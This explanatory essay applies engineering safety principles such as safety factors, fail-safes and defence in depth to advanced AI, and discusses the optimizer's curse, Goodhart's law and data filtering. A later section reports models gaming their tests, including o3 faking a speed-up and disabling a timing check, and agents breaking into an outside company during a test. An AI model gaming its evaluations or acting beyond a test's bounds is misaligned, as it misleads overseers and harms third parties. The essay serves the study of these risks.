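# Engineering safety principles as models for bounding advanced AI: safety margins, limiters and fail-safe design

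## What do engineers do to keep a machine within safe bounds?

Safety engineering means designing and running machines, structures and industrial processes so that they do not injure people, even when parts break, operators make mistakes or conditions are worse than expected. Its methods come from bridges, steam boilers, railways, chemical plants, aircraft and nuclear reactors. Over the past decade, researchers have begun to apply these methods to artificial intelligence (AI). Some go further and regard AI safety as a branch of safety engineering, a view that *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) calls the Engineering Conception. Whether the methods work for AI depends on what each one requires, which is easiest to see in the machines they were first developed for.

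In *Principles of engineering safety*, Möller and Hansson (2008) collected 24 principles from the engineering literature and sorted them into four families: inherently safe design, safety reserves, safe fail and procedural safeguards. Sven Ove Hansson, a philosopher of technology in Stockholm, had already drawn up a shorter list that includes chains of independent barriers as a separate item. The two lists overlap heavily and together cover most of what a designer can do to make a dangerous machine safer.

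### The four families, and barriers in a chain

Inherently safe design removes a hazard from a system instead of guarding against it. Varshney (2016), in *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning*, gives the example of an airship, which is safe from a hydrogen fire if its designer leaves hydrogen out of the lifting gas. Keeping the hydrogen and adding equipment to stop it igniting would leave the hazard on board and make safety depend on the equipment. For the same reason, engineers prefer fireproof materials to flammable ones kept cool, and a low-pressure reaction to a violent one inside a strong vessel. Leveson (2006), in the MIT lecture notes *Basic Design for Safety Principles*, ranks eliminating the hazard first in a standard order of preference, followed by making it less likely, controlling it once it occurs and, last, limiting the damage.

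Many hazards cannot go. A bridge has to carry weight, and weight is what brings bridges down, so the engineer builds in a reserve. There are two ways to state its size. The safety factor is a ratio, the load a structure can bear divided by the load it is expected to meet. The safety margin is a difference, the distance between the point of failure and the permitted operating point. Suppose the heaviest traffic that an engineer expects, and that the authorities permit, weighs 500 tonnes, and the bridge would fail at 1,000 tonnes:

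$$\text{safety factor} = \frac{1000}{500} = 2 \qquad\qquad \text{safety margin} = 1000 - 500 = 500 \text{ tonnes}$$

The two measures lead to different requirements when the load changes. If the expected traffic rises to 600 tonnes, an engineer who must keep the factor at 2 needs a bridge that bears 1,200 tonnes, while one who must keep a margin of 500 tonnes needs only 1,100. Errors in the estimates use up the reserve. Suppose the traffic on the original bridge is 40% heavier than planned (700 tonnes) and the steel is 25% weaker (so that the bridge fails at 750 tonnes). The bridge still stands, but with only 50 tonnes to spare and a true safety factor of about 1.07. Either error alone would have left at least 250 tonnes to spare.

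Explicit numbers of this kind are fairly recent. *Safe Design* (Hansson, 2006) traces the term "safety factor" to a manual of 1858 and reports that the German railway engineer Wöhler recommended a factor of 2 for tension in the 1860s. A safety factor normally guards against one type of failure, so the same part may need one factor for bending out of shape and another for metal fatigue. Margins are more common when the quantity is a distance, such as the minimum separation between aircraft in flight.

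In safe fail, the third family, engineers accept that the machine will sometimes stop working and design it to stop harmlessly. The classic example is the dead man's handle on a train. The driver has to hold it for the train to keep running, so a driver who falls asleep lets go and the train stops. Nobody has to notice, and no signal has to get through. The train has failed at its job, but it is in a safe state. The safety valve on a steam boiler and the automatic shutdown of a nuclear reactor use the same principle. Hansson's shorter list puts such devices under "negative feedback", because the dangerous condition itself triggers the correction.

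Procedural safeguards are the things people do around the machine, such as training, audits, posted warnings, maintenance and incident reporting. They cost little to add but depend on people keeping them up.

Engineers also combine several of these measures in series, with each meant to hold if the one before it fails. This arrangement is called multiple barriers, or defence in depth. Hansson's example is Sweden's plan for nuclear waste, which encloses the waste in a copper canister. Bentonite clay surrounds the canister, cushioning it against small movements of the rock and filtering anything that leaks. The clay is surrounded by deep rock, which the planners chose because little would travel through it to the surface. By the usual standards of probabilistic analysis, the repository doesn't need all of these barriers, but the planners want them anyway, for a reason that also applies to safety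 reserves.

### Guarding against what nobody can calculate

Decision theorists distinguish risk from uncertainty. Under risk, a person knows the probabilities of the possible outcomes but not which one will happen, as at a roulette table. Under uncertainty, as in Hansson's example of choosing between two dinner parties, a person also lacks trustworthy probabilities and sometimes even a full list of possible outcomes. Almost every real decision involves some uncertainty, so an engineer who works with known probabilities has usually chosen to simplify.

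Standard accounts of structural mechanics give five sources of failure that a safety factor has to cover:

1. loads higher than the designer foresaw;
2. materials worse than the designer foresaw;
3. an imperfect theory of how the structure fails;
4. failure mechanisms that nobody knows about;
5. human error, for instance in the design.

Loads and material properties vary, and engineers can often describe the variation with a probability distribution. But the estimates are least reliable for rare extremes, which matter most for safety. If tests put a material's average strength at 100 units, with a standard deviation of 15, two common bell-like curves, the gamma and the lognormal, both fit the data. Both give about a 26% chance that a given piece is weaker than 90. For a piece weaker than 50, the gamma curve gives about 21 chances in a million and the lognormal about 2.4, a ninefold difference,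 and engineers could not determine which curve is right with any ordinary number of tests. They call this problem distribution arbitrariness. Hansson counts it among the main reasons why engineers still use safety factors even against dangers that they would, in theory, prefer to treat as probabilities.

A wrong theory, an unknown mechanism or a slip in the arithmetic is a worse problem, because it lies in the calculation itself. It is hard to see how engineers could adjust a calculation for the possibility that it is mistaken. A reserve helps because it works without anyone knowing which error has occurred. The bridge with a safety factor of 2 survives a moderate overload, a poor batch of steel or a modest arithmetic error, whether or not anyone anticipated it.

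Hansson argues for extra barriers with the example of lifeboats. The *Titanic* had sixteen watertight compartments, four of which could flood without danger. People believed the ship was unsinkable, and it carried lifeboats for only about half of those on board. Hansson then imagines a shipbuilder who offers a convincing plan for an unsinkable ship. A probabilistic analysis finds a minute chance of sinking, and an economic analysis finds that lifeboats would cost more than a billion dollars per expected life saved, money that would save far more people elsewhere. Hansson argues that the naval engineer should still include lifeboats, because the calculations may be wrong and the result could be catastrophic if they are.

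The possibility that a safety analysis is wrong can raise the risk far above the calculated figure. As an invented example, suppose the calculated chance of a ship sinking is one in a billion. If there is a one in a thousand chance that the analysis has missed something serious, and a one in a hundred chance that the ship sinks in that case, the chance of sinking is about one in 100,000. That is ten thousand times the official figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of error.

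One could object that this calculation only turns the uncertainty back into risk. Varshney acknowledges that some decision theorists think all uncertainty can be expressed in probabilities, but keeps the distinction between risk and uncertainty. However, nobody can vouch for the one-in-a-thousand figure. A more serious objection is that the argument has no natural stopping point. It supports lifeboats, but it equally supports a second set of lifeboats and a rescue ship sailing alongside. Hansson leaves the stopping point to the engineer's judgement, which is honest but gives little help with a budget. The argument does establish that a low calculated probability is not by itself a reason to remove a barrier.

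### From bridges to trained models

A trained AI model is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers inside it. Engineers do not write its behaviour line by line. A training process adjusts the numbers, over a large collection of examples, until the outputs score well on some chosen measure. In the standard textbook form, with $m$ examples, each consisting of an input $x_i$ and a correct answer $y_i$, training looks for the function $h$ with the lowest average error:

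$$R^{emp}_m(h) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} L\big(h(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Here $L$, the loss, measures how far the model's output is from the correct answer. The debate now centres on general-purpose models, which Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) define in the second *International AI Safety Report* as able to perform a wide variety of tasks. Developers refine these models after the initial training and connect many of them to tools such as web browsers and program code. A model that uses tools to take sequences of actions, rather than only answering questions, is called an agent.

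Training nearly always improves a proxy, a score that stands in for what people want. Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016), in *On the Safety of Machine Learning*, describe a model for deciding which of the rural poor in India should get loans for solar panels. Including the applicant's surname improved the model's accuracy, the proxy, by a couple of percentage points. But surnames in that region also strongly indicate religion and caste, so using them made the model less fair, and therefore worse by the standard society cared about.

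Varshney was early to apply Möller and Hansson's four families to machine learning, and he started from the formula above. Minimising an average deals with risk but not with uncertainty, which arises in at least three ways. The training examples may come from a different population than the cases the model is later used on. Some kinds of case may hardly appear among the examples, so the model's answers to them are guesswork. And a good average over millions of cases doesn't guarantee good results for a hospital that uses the model on a handful of patients.

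He proposes a machine learning counterpart for each family of safety measures. For inherently safe design, he proposes models that people can read and that use only features that cause the outcome, which excludes accidental patterns in the data. For safety reserves, he proposes training that limits how badly the model can do under the worst plausible assumption about the data. For safe fail, he proposes a model that declines to answer and passes the case to a person. For procedural safeguards, he proposes interfaces designed to keep non-specialists from misusing the system, and open code and data that outsiders can audit.

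Varshney and Alemzadeh describe an IBM project in which readable rules helped. The team wanted to predict which employees would resign within six months, and insisted on a model whose rules people could read. The rules showed that some of the best predictors reflected contracts requiring staff from a company IBM had acquired to stay for a fixed period. That pattern was about to disappear, and an unreadable model could have relied on it without anyone knowing. This was a favourable case, though, because the model was small enough to read and a person decided whether to act on its predictions. The paper also covers surgical robots and self-driving cars, and its authors knew of no self-driving system with an inherently safe design.

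Later writers widened the list. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, a guide to analysing catastrophic risks from AI, recommend redundancy, defence in depth, transparency, fail-safes and loose coupling, which means connecting parts so that a failure in one does not spread quickly to the rest. They add the principle of least privilege, under which each agent gets only the permissions its task requires, and separation of duties, under which no single agent can control or misuse the whole system. The *Safe Design Principles* page of Hendrycks's textbook, AI Safety Book, lists eight main features that are much the same, except that negative feedback and antifragility (growing stronger after failures) replace loose coupling. The page illustrates its list with household fuses, many-stranded bridge cables and locked cockpit doors. Least privilege and separation of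 duties have no counterpart in bridge design, because they guard against someone who might misuse access.

### Five assumptions underneath

The principles rest on facts about ordinary machines, such as bridges and boilers, that engineers seldom have to state. Five of these facts matter when the principles are applied to advanced AI.

A safety factor of 2 is meaningful because engineers can measure both load and strength in the same unit, such as tonnes. They find the load by weighing traffic and the strength by breaking samples of steel. Without a common unit, they could not calculate the ratio of strength to load or the difference between them.

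In ordinary engineering, the hazard usually does not respond to the safeguard. Wind does not shift to the weakest girder because an engineer has strengthened the others. This is less true where people are involved. Hansson cites evidence that drivers of cars with better brakes drove faster or braked later, and so lost some of the safety they had gained. Hendrycks and Mazeika reserve the word "threat" for a hazard with intent to exploit a vulnerability, and most hazards in structural engineering have no intent.

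A fail-safe works only if the machine can reach a harmless condition in time and stay there until help arrives. The dead man's handle is useful because a stopped train is harmless. An aircraft at cruising height has no equivalent, because switching off its engines would create a new emergency.

Engineers try to design barriers that fail independently, so that the failure of one doesn't change the odds of another failing. If two such barriers each fail once in a hundred trials, both fail together once in ten thousand. If one cause can defeat both, which engineers call a common-cause failure, the pair may be hardly better than a single barrier. The *Titanic*'s compartments were designed as separate barriers, but one iceberg opened too many of them for the ship to stay afloat. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, likewise argue that the success of defence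 in depth for AI depends on how far the failures of its layers are correlated.

Behaviour inside the tested range predicts behaviour just outside it. A bridge that has carried 900 tonnes without strain will carry 901. In *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*, the computer scientist David Parnas (1985) explained that continuous functions describe the products of traditional engineering, so a small change in input always produces a correspondingly small change in output. Such a system can have "no hidden surprises" as long as its components stay within their normal operating range, and engineers test to make sure that they do.

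## What changes when the machine is searching for the best result?

The main objection to applying engineers' safety principles to AI is that a hazard from an optimiser, a process or system that searches among options for the one that scores highest on some measure, responds to the safeguard. If an inspector checks 99 of a bridge's 100 rivets, the one he missed is only a small weakness, because the wind puts no extra load on it. But when a designer rules out 99 of 100 harmful ways to get a high score, an optimiser that finds the last one will choose it if it scores better than every harmless option.

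AI systems can involve search in two ways. Developers search while they build a system: they train many versions, or let a training process adjust one version millions of times, and keep whatever scores best. The finished system may also search while it runs, by comparing possible actions and taking the one with the highest predicted score. A system doesn't need intelligence to be selected during development, since even a thermostat can score best among many thermostats by luck. Planning while running does require intelligence, and a system that plans can also include the safeguards in its calculations, much as a chess program includes its opponent's pieces.

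Development may also produce planners unintentionally. *Useful Does Not Mean Secure*, an online essay on AI and security, quotes the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano's argument that if training searches over systems that understand the world well, it may come across some that seek influence. These would score well too, because scoring well is a good way to gain influence. Christiano says he does not know how often this would happen.

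### The best score is partly luck

Picking the option that scores best tends to lead to disappointment, even when nobody is planning anything and the tests are fair. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, considered a decision maker who estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate. Each estimate contains some error but is right on average. The winning option tends to be one whose error was favourable, so its true value is, on average, lower than its estimate.

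A short proof appears in a set of engineering lecture notes, Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*. Let $v_i$ be the true value of option $i$ and $\hat v_i$ its estimate. Let $w$ be the option with the highest estimate and $b$ the option that is truly best. Then

$$\hat v_w - v_w \;\ge\; \hat v_w - v_b \;\ge\; \hat v_b - v_b$$

The left inequality holds because no option is truly better than $b$, and the right one because no option has a higher estimate than $w$. The estimate of $b$ is correct on average, so the last expression averages zero. The first expression, which is how much the estimate overstates the winner, must therefore average zero or more.

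The size of the effect depends on how many options there are. Suppose a company has a number of candidate designs for an AI system, all of them exactly as safe as the minimum that a regulator would accept. The company scores each design with a safety test whose errors follow a normal curve and are independent of each other. To be careful, the regulator approves only designs that score at least three standard deviations above the minimum. Smith and Winkler worked out the average overstatement for up to ten options, and formulas collected in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* extend it to larger numbers:

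| Designs tested | Average overstatement of the best score (standard deviations) | Chance that some design clears the 3-sigma margin by noise alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.13% |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.4% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.3% |
| 100 | 2.5 | 13% |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 74% |

The margin that almost never failed for a single design fails about three times in four when the company can pick from a thousand. The last column is calculated from each design's 99.865% chance of staying below the line. The chance that all thousand do is 0.99865 to the power of 1,000, or about 26%.

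If the errors follow a normal curve, a regulator who knew about the search could correct for it. To bring the chance back down to 0.13% with a thousand candidates, the margin would have to rise from 3 to about 4.7 standard deviations, which seems manageable. Further search adds little, because the average overstatement never exceeds $\sqrt{2 \ln n}$ standard deviations for $n$ candidates. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) uses this standard bound to analyze AI systems that generate many answers and keep the best-scoring one. Even a million designs would give an average of only about 4.9. But these figures require the normal curve to hold several standard deviations out, where engineers testing steel cannot tell one plausible curve from another. Theorems on heavy-tailed errors confirm that if large errors are more common than the normal curve implies, a wide search will find them.

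The overstatement is also largest when the designs are identical. It shrinks when one option is clearly better than the rest, because the decision maker usually picks that option. (Smith and Winkler (2007) had to correct some of their figures for this case, but the pattern held.) It also shrinks when the options share errors. For example, two equally good options might have estimates that are each as likely to be too high as too low by a fixed amount. The winner's estimate is too high 75% of the time if the errors are independent, because only one of the two has to be too high, but it is too high only half the time, and right on average, if the errors always match. Versions of an AI model that come from the same data and face the same test probably share many errors, so the thousand designs in the table overstate the problem. But when the shared error is favourable, every candidate looks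 safer than it is, and comparing them will not reveal the error.

If all the estimates are equally reliable, the option with the highest score is still the best bet, but it is a mistake to believe its score. This mistake matters more for safety than for most decisions, because a safety margin is a claim about how safe a design is, not whether it is safer than the alternatives.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat every estimate sceptically and pull it back towards what one would have expected beforehand. If the true values of designs vary around an average $\mu$ with variance $s^2$, and the test adds errors with variance $e^2$, the corrected estimate is

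$$\mu + \frac{s^2}{s^2 + e^2}\,(\hat v_i - \mu)$$

If the test is precise, the fraction is close to 1 and the correction barely changes the score. If the designs barely differ, the fraction is close to 0 and the score gets almost no weight. The correction removes the curse, but only for someone who knows $\mu$, $s^2$ and $e^2$. Ben-Haim asks where the decision maker is supposed to get these probabilities. For a new kind of AI system there may be no good answer, which makes the problem one of uncertainty again, rather than risk.

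*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) measured the effect in language models that improve themselves. Small models from the Qwen family repeatedly rewrote their own instructions for tasks such as sorting questions by type and solving maths word problems. In each round the model wrote four new versions, and the loop kept the best one if it beat the current version on a set of test items. Hu and Tang measured true accuracy on 600 other items that played no part in the selection. When the loop reused the same 16 test items in every round, the final score on them was 13 to 20 percentage points above the true accuracy. With 256 items the gap was 1 to 5 points.

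Most of the rewrites were harmful. The first rewrite often helped, but only 4% to 39% of later ones, depending on the setting, improved on the version they were meant to replace. Hu and Tang's mathematical model includes a case in which every proposed change does the same small amount of harm and the loop uses fresh test items each time. The loop still accepts some changes by luck, so true performance drifts downwards while every accepted change appears to be a gain. In the experiments, stricter rules for accepting changes did no better over whole runs than keeping whatever scored higher. It did help to score the starting version and the current one on 64 items that the loop had never used for selection. This removed the bias on average, although a single estimate was still off by about 6 points.

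These models were small, and the scores measured accuracy, not safety. But the statistics apply whatever the score measures, and a developer who keeps adjusting a model until it passes the same safety test is doing something similar.

Planning is open to the same error. A system that chooses actions by predicted value will tend to choose those whose value it has overestimated. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) argues that in automated decisions generally, even if the predictive model is highly accurate on its training data, optimisation can exploit the remaining errors and make the chosen policy look far better than it is.

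### When the score measures the wrong thing

Many scores have faults that more testing would not average out, unlike the random errors considered so far. Discussing monetary policy in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to break down when policymakers use them for control. Goodhart's law is usually summarized as saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In 2018 David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant divided the law into four forms, which call for different remedies.

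The table above shows the regressional form. The proxy equals the true goal plus some noise, so choosing the highest proxy value also selects for noise. Hu and Tang call the downward drift in their model regressional. A larger or fresh set of test items reduces this drift.

In the extremal form, the proxy tracks the goal across the ordinary range but not at the extremes, which is where a strong search ends up. A patient who takes two painkillers feels better than one who takes none, but taking fifty would be dangerous. In a well-known AI example, an agent that learned to play a boat-racing game circled one area indefinitely, hitting the same targets for points, and never finished the race. The designers had presumably taken points as a sign of progress round the course. Scoring a thousand more races in the same way would have confirmed the agent's high score, because the score itself was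 accurate.

The causal form arises when the proxy and the goal are correlated but changing the proxy does not change the goal. Most houses with silent smoke alarms are not on fire, but removing an alarm's battery keeps it silent without preventing a fire.

In the adversarial form, someone with other aims learns what the proxy is and exploits it, which an ordinary load on a bridge does not do. Website owners exploited Google's search rankings this way, and *Useful Does Not Mean Secure* describes how Google's engineers had to become experts in security as a result.

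*Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) describes Goodhart's curse, a combination of the optimizer's curse and Goodhart's law in which a system that maximises a measure also tends to maximise the gap between the measure and the target. According to the paper, even when a system accepts an option that is good enough, the result still tends to be worse than expected.

The obvious response to a bad strategy is to forbid it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned of the dangers of advanced AI, argues that this often fails because the system moves to what he calls the nearest unblocked strategy. Whatever gave the forbidden action its high score usually gives a high score to close variants as well. If the best of these still scores above everything the designer would approve of, the optimiser will pick it. For an optimiser that picks the highest-scoring action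 still allowed, the ban works only if

$$\max_{a \,\in\, \text{harmful},\; a \,\notin\, \text{banned}} U(a) \;<\; \max_{a \,\in\, \text{acceptable}} U(a)$$

where $U(a)$ is the score of action $a$. Suppose the best acceptable action scores 80 and twenty harmful ones score more. A designer who bans nineteen of them has changed the method but not prevented the harm. A system choosing at random among a thousand permitted actions would hit the one remaining harmful action once in a thousand tries. That difference is the reason for proposals such as quantilizers, which choose at random from the better ordinary actions instead of taking the single best.

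*Useful Does Not Mean Secure* illustrates the argument with a prison whose staff let inmates work in the offices. Some of the inmates begin digging a tunnel in office block 17. If the staff start watching that block, the inmates will dig in block 18 instead. The extra surveillance improves the work done in block 17 but does not make the prison more secure.

The inequality also implies that the argument does not apply if the ban covers the whole class of harmful actions, for instance because the machine has no physical means of performing any of them. Nor does it apply if acceptable actions already score best, which is what developers try to achieve when they train a model to behave well. The argument is strongest against lists of forbidden actions that a designer extends after each incident.

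### The comparison with computer security

If a system searches for whatever its constraints have missed, the closest engineering parallel may be a field that already deals with intelligent attackers. Yudkowsky's comparison of AI safety with computer security appears in Arbital's *AI safety mindset*, a page on a website that carried much of his writing. According to Arbital, a bridge engineer searches through possible designs until one stays up. A security engineer needs a design that holds against every attack that an opponent can think of. In logical notation, the two tasks are

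$$\text{bridge: } \exists d\; \text{Stands}(d) \qquad\qquad \text{security: } \exists d\; \forall a\; \text{Survives}(d, a)$$

where $d$ is a design, $a$ is an attack, $\exists$ means "there is" and $\forall$ means "for every". The second task is harder to accomplish, and it is also harder to know that one has accomplished it, since a design that has survived every attack so far may fall to the next. Most good-faith bridge designs by competent engineers turn out fairly well, while most new encryption schemes turn out to be insecure.

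Arbital offers the notation as a metaphor, but it slightly understates what a bridge must withstand, since a bridge also has to survive every wind and load within its specification. The engineer's job is easier because she can measure the range of loads in advance and the loads don't depend on which design she chose, whereas an attacker studies the design before choosing how to attack it.

Arbital's example of an AI system in the attacker's role is AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent that maximises a reward signal. Marcus Hutter, who devised AIXI, imagined that its creators would control the signal and use it to train the agent. His student Nick Hay, with Yudkowsky and others, pointed out that AIXI would get more reward by seizing the signal for itself. It would then be working as specified, because the formula defines an agent that maximises the signal. AIXI cannot run on any real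 computer, so the example shows what perfect search implies for a badly chosen goal, but not how close real systems come to that.

The comparison also gives reason to be wary of complicated safeguards. The makers of the German Enigma cipher machine added a reflecting wheel that sent each letter back through the other wheels a second time. This made the encryption more elaborate, but it also meant that no letter could be encrypted as itself, a regularity that codebreakers found very useful.

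Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who co-wrote a standard AI textbook, takes a different lesson from bridges, that AI researchers should treat safety as part of building AI. *Useful Does Not Mean Secure* reports that he often describes "building bridges that stay up" as an integral part of bridge building, not a field of its own. The essay extends the analogy to a bridge that, if its builders get it slightly wrong, looks for its own weak points and hides them until it can bring itself down. This is compatible with Russell's view about who should be responsible for safety, since it concerns how difficult the job may be.

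Other researchers expect less trouble. In a debate that the essay quotes, Francesca Rossi agreed that it would be easy to build a coffee-fetching machine with the wrong values but asked, "why would we do this?" Yann LeCun said that only an incompetent designer would leave out a way to add new terms to the objective when unexpected bad behaviour appeared. That answer works for a machine whose faults show up early and do limited damage, but it is much weaker against an intruder, who may already be inside the system by the time anyone notices.

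### Is AI really like that?

Arbital concedes that the comparison is imperfect, because the AI is not an adversary if everything goes right. A reply posted beneath *Useful Does Not Mean Secure* builds on this point, arguing that security is so difficult that developers would do better to avoid creating a powerful adversary than to defend against one. They might do this in steps, using each generation of safe systems to help design a slightly more capable one. A detector that looks for adversarial behaviour during training would not yet face a determined opponent. It would still need a very low failure rate, because a single miss could let an opponent develop, but engineers know how to pursue low failure rates. The reply assumes that capabilities rise gradually, and its author expected to be much less optimistic if they jumped.

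Some critics go further and argue that machine learning is far more forgiving than rocketry or cryptography. Developers can often double a model's size or its training data and get a system that works as well or better, whereas a rocket with fuel tanks twice the size would explode. Developers can also swap parts of an AI system without breaking it. These critics say such changes should have failed if small departures from a perfect design were fatal. Defenders of the comparison answer that it concerns pointing the system at the right target, not getting it to work. They argue that a rocket will miss the moon if its navigators double one figure in the course calculation, even if its engines are reliable.

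Both sides have a point, but the evidence about tolerance concerns changes that developers made without looking for damaging ones. Tolerating such changes is good evidence that a system will withstand accidents, but poor evidence that it will withstand changes found by searching. Image classifiers, for example, usually cope with random specks in a photograph, but someone who searches for the right pattern of specks, too faint for a person to see, can make them mistake one object for another.

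The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the broadest case for using ordinary engineering in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They think discussions of control focus too much on the extremes of leaving safety decisions to the model and having a person approve every action. Many established methods lie between these extremes, including circuit breakers, which stop a system when some measurement crosses a threshold, and fail-safes. Stock exchanges adopted new circuit breakers after the Flash Crash of 2010, in which automated trading is thought to have played a part. Narayanan and Kapoor take the principle of least privilege from computer security and, from interface design, the idea of making actions reversible. They also suggest having simpler, more reliable AI systems supervise more capable ones.

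Narayanan and Kapoor respond to the worry about search by arguing that a system has to perform well in less important settings before anyone gives it control of something important. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible ignores traffic laws or steals the paperclips, people will switch it off and redesign it long before it runs a factory. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that AI systems have already shown some deceptive behaviour, but they regard deception as an engineering problem. Defenders have the advantage that they can inspect the inside of the system, and they can place further defences around it. Narayanan and Kapoor also concede that training a system to maximise a single objective over a long period is notorious for producing results like the circling boat, but they expect such agents to be more ineffective than dangerous in the open world.

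Their argument explicitly assumes that AI systems will not be meaningfully more capable than people working with AI, which would make control much more tractable. Yudkowsky's comparison concerns machines that are more capable than that. Both sides would use security methods, since least privilege already comes from a field that assumes attackers. Their disagreement is narrower, and concerns how capable the machine will become and whether early tests will weed out the systems that exploit faulty goals.

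In a later essay for the institute, Kapoor and Narayanan defend their position against the journalist Derek Thompson, who finds it convincing on jobs but not on risks. They focus mainly on people misusing AI, and argue for strengthening society's defences instead of restricting access to the technology. One of their examples concerns search, though they do not return to fail-safes. Programs that automatically search for software flaws have outperformed unaided people for years, and anyone can download them. Defenders used these programs on their own systems, to which they had deeper access than attackers did, and software became more secure. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the balance between attack and defence was completely upset for a time in the early days of internet attacks.

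The example shows that builders can use an optimiser to find weak points first. This helps only if they can repair those weak points before someone else exploits them. A flaw in a program is also fairly clearly defined, for example as a crash or a data leak, but nobody has an equally clear test for whether a system is pursuing the wrong goal.

*What if we approach AI safety like a technical engineering safety problem*, an online post by someone with some knowledge of safety work in oil and gas, applies hazard reviews, risk matrices and similar traditional methods to AI. But it warns that these methods were made for bounded problems and may suit fairly predictable AI tools better than powerful agents.

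### Models that game their tests

Narayanan and Kapoor's filter depends on tests that expose bad behaviour, so it matters whether models game tests. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported in June 2025 that several leading models had cheated on its programming tasks. In one task, METR asked OpenAI's o3 to make a piece of code run faster. Instead, o3 found the correct answer that the scoring program had already computed and returned it. It also disabled a function that the timing relied on. When METR asked o3 afterwards whether such behaviour matched what the user had wanted, it answered no all ten times.

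A year later the problem affected one of METR's main measurements. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In its June 2026 report on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR scored the attempts in which the model had cheated. METR did not consider the figures robust. The highest estimate was more than 20 times the lowest. An engineer who knew a beam's strength only to within a factor of 20 could not tell whether a safety factor of 2 left ample margin or none.

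The result partly supports both sides. METR noticed the cheating, as one would expect if it is an engineering problem that developers can monitor. But the time-horizon test is the sort of early trial that is supposed to filter out systems that pursue a goal too literally, and this time it could not produce a usable number. METR could also score only the cheating it recognised. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents went further and broke into the company Hugging Face from inside a test, which shows that a system searching for a better score can act outside the test.

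None of this requires a model to intend harm. Hu and Tang's loops inflated their scores through selection alone, without any intent to deceive. Training that rewards passing a test will strengthen whatever passes it, including shortcuts that the test's designers overlooked. o3's answers are evidence that it could recognise its conduct as unwanted when asked, but they do not establish why it acted as it did, let alone that it had a lasting aim of its own.

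An optimiser can exploit a gap without any hostility, so its motive may make little difference to a designer who has to close that particular gap. Motive matters a great deal for testing, however. Fresh tasks with better-protected scoring should gradually expose a system that merely exploits faulty scores, but a system concealing its aims would have a reason to pass those tasks honestly.

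## Can the hazard be designed out of an AI system?

Chemical engineers have worked out in more detail than most how to remove a hazard instead of guarding against it. Trevor Kletz, a British chemical engineer who promoted this approach from the 1970s, summarized it as "what you don't have, can't leak". The Bhopal disaster of 1984 became the standard illustration. Methyl isocyanate, the gas that killed thousands of people there, was an intermediate in the plant's pesticide production, yet the plant stored tens of tonnes of it in tanks. A plant that used up the chemical as fast as it made it would have had very little to leak.

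Engineers now usually sort Kletz's advice into four moves. Each has a rough counterpart in AI research:

| Move | In a chemical plant | Closest AI proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Minimise | Keep less of the dangerous substance on site | Filter dangerous knowledge out of the training data |
| Substitute | Use a safer substance or reaction | Build a system that predicts instead of one that acts |
| Moderate | Use the substance in a milder form, for instance diluted | Stop rewarding a system for the later results of its actions |
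| Simplify | Leave out complications that invite mistakes | Use models whose rules people can read |

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Language models learn from enormous collections of text, some of which could help someone build a weapon. Developers usually address this after the main training by teaching the model to refuse certain requests, but the knowledge stays in the model. Anyone who can download the model's weights (the adjustable numbers inside it) can undo the refusals with a little further training, called fine-tuning. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried removing the hazardous text before training.

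Their test case was biology related to biological weapons but fairly harmless in itself. They filtered the text in two stages. A simple program first searched each document for words on a blocklist and cleared more than 90% of the documents. A small language model then reviewed the rest and decided which to discard. The filtering took less than 1% as much computing as the training. In the strictest version, the team skipped the second stage and discarded everything the blocklist caught, about 8% of the documents. They then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on filtered and unfiltered text.

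The models' ignorance was hard to measure, because a model that knows nothing can score 46% on the standard four-option test by always choosing the longest answer. O'Brien and colleagues dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a harder test in which the model never saw the options side by side, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it. They saw no loss in unrelated abilities. The filtered models also withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens (word fragments) of the filtered-out material, over ten times as much as the best safeguards added after training could withstand.

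O'Brien and colleagues admit that 10,000 steps is not many, since anyone who can run a hundred can probably run thousands. They expect the bottleneck to be good training text. The public collection of texts and questions they used cost its makers more than $200,000.

Later work has mostly confirmed both the effect and its limits. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing. With whole-document filtering, the fraction was about one thirtieth. The token-filtered model scored close to chance on medical exam questions, and one of its answers described bone cysts as a type of bacteria.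 The effect grew with model size.

In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) saw the same growth in models trained on proteins instead of text. But fine-tuning on the missing data restored the lost ability with little compute, even in the largest model they trained. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) went beyond filtering by adjusting the model at intervals during the main training to make it worse at the unwanted subject. A model with a billion weights then needed over 20 times as much fine-tuning text to catch up with an unfiltered model as it did after filtering alone.

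All of these models are small by current standards, and none of the experiments removed a real weapons capability. They do give good reason to think that leaving knowledge out of training works better than suppressing it afterwards. Once the weights are public, though, filtering mainly makes a dangerous ability harder to acquire, and someone with the right data may still acquire it with little effort.

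### A predictor in place of an agent

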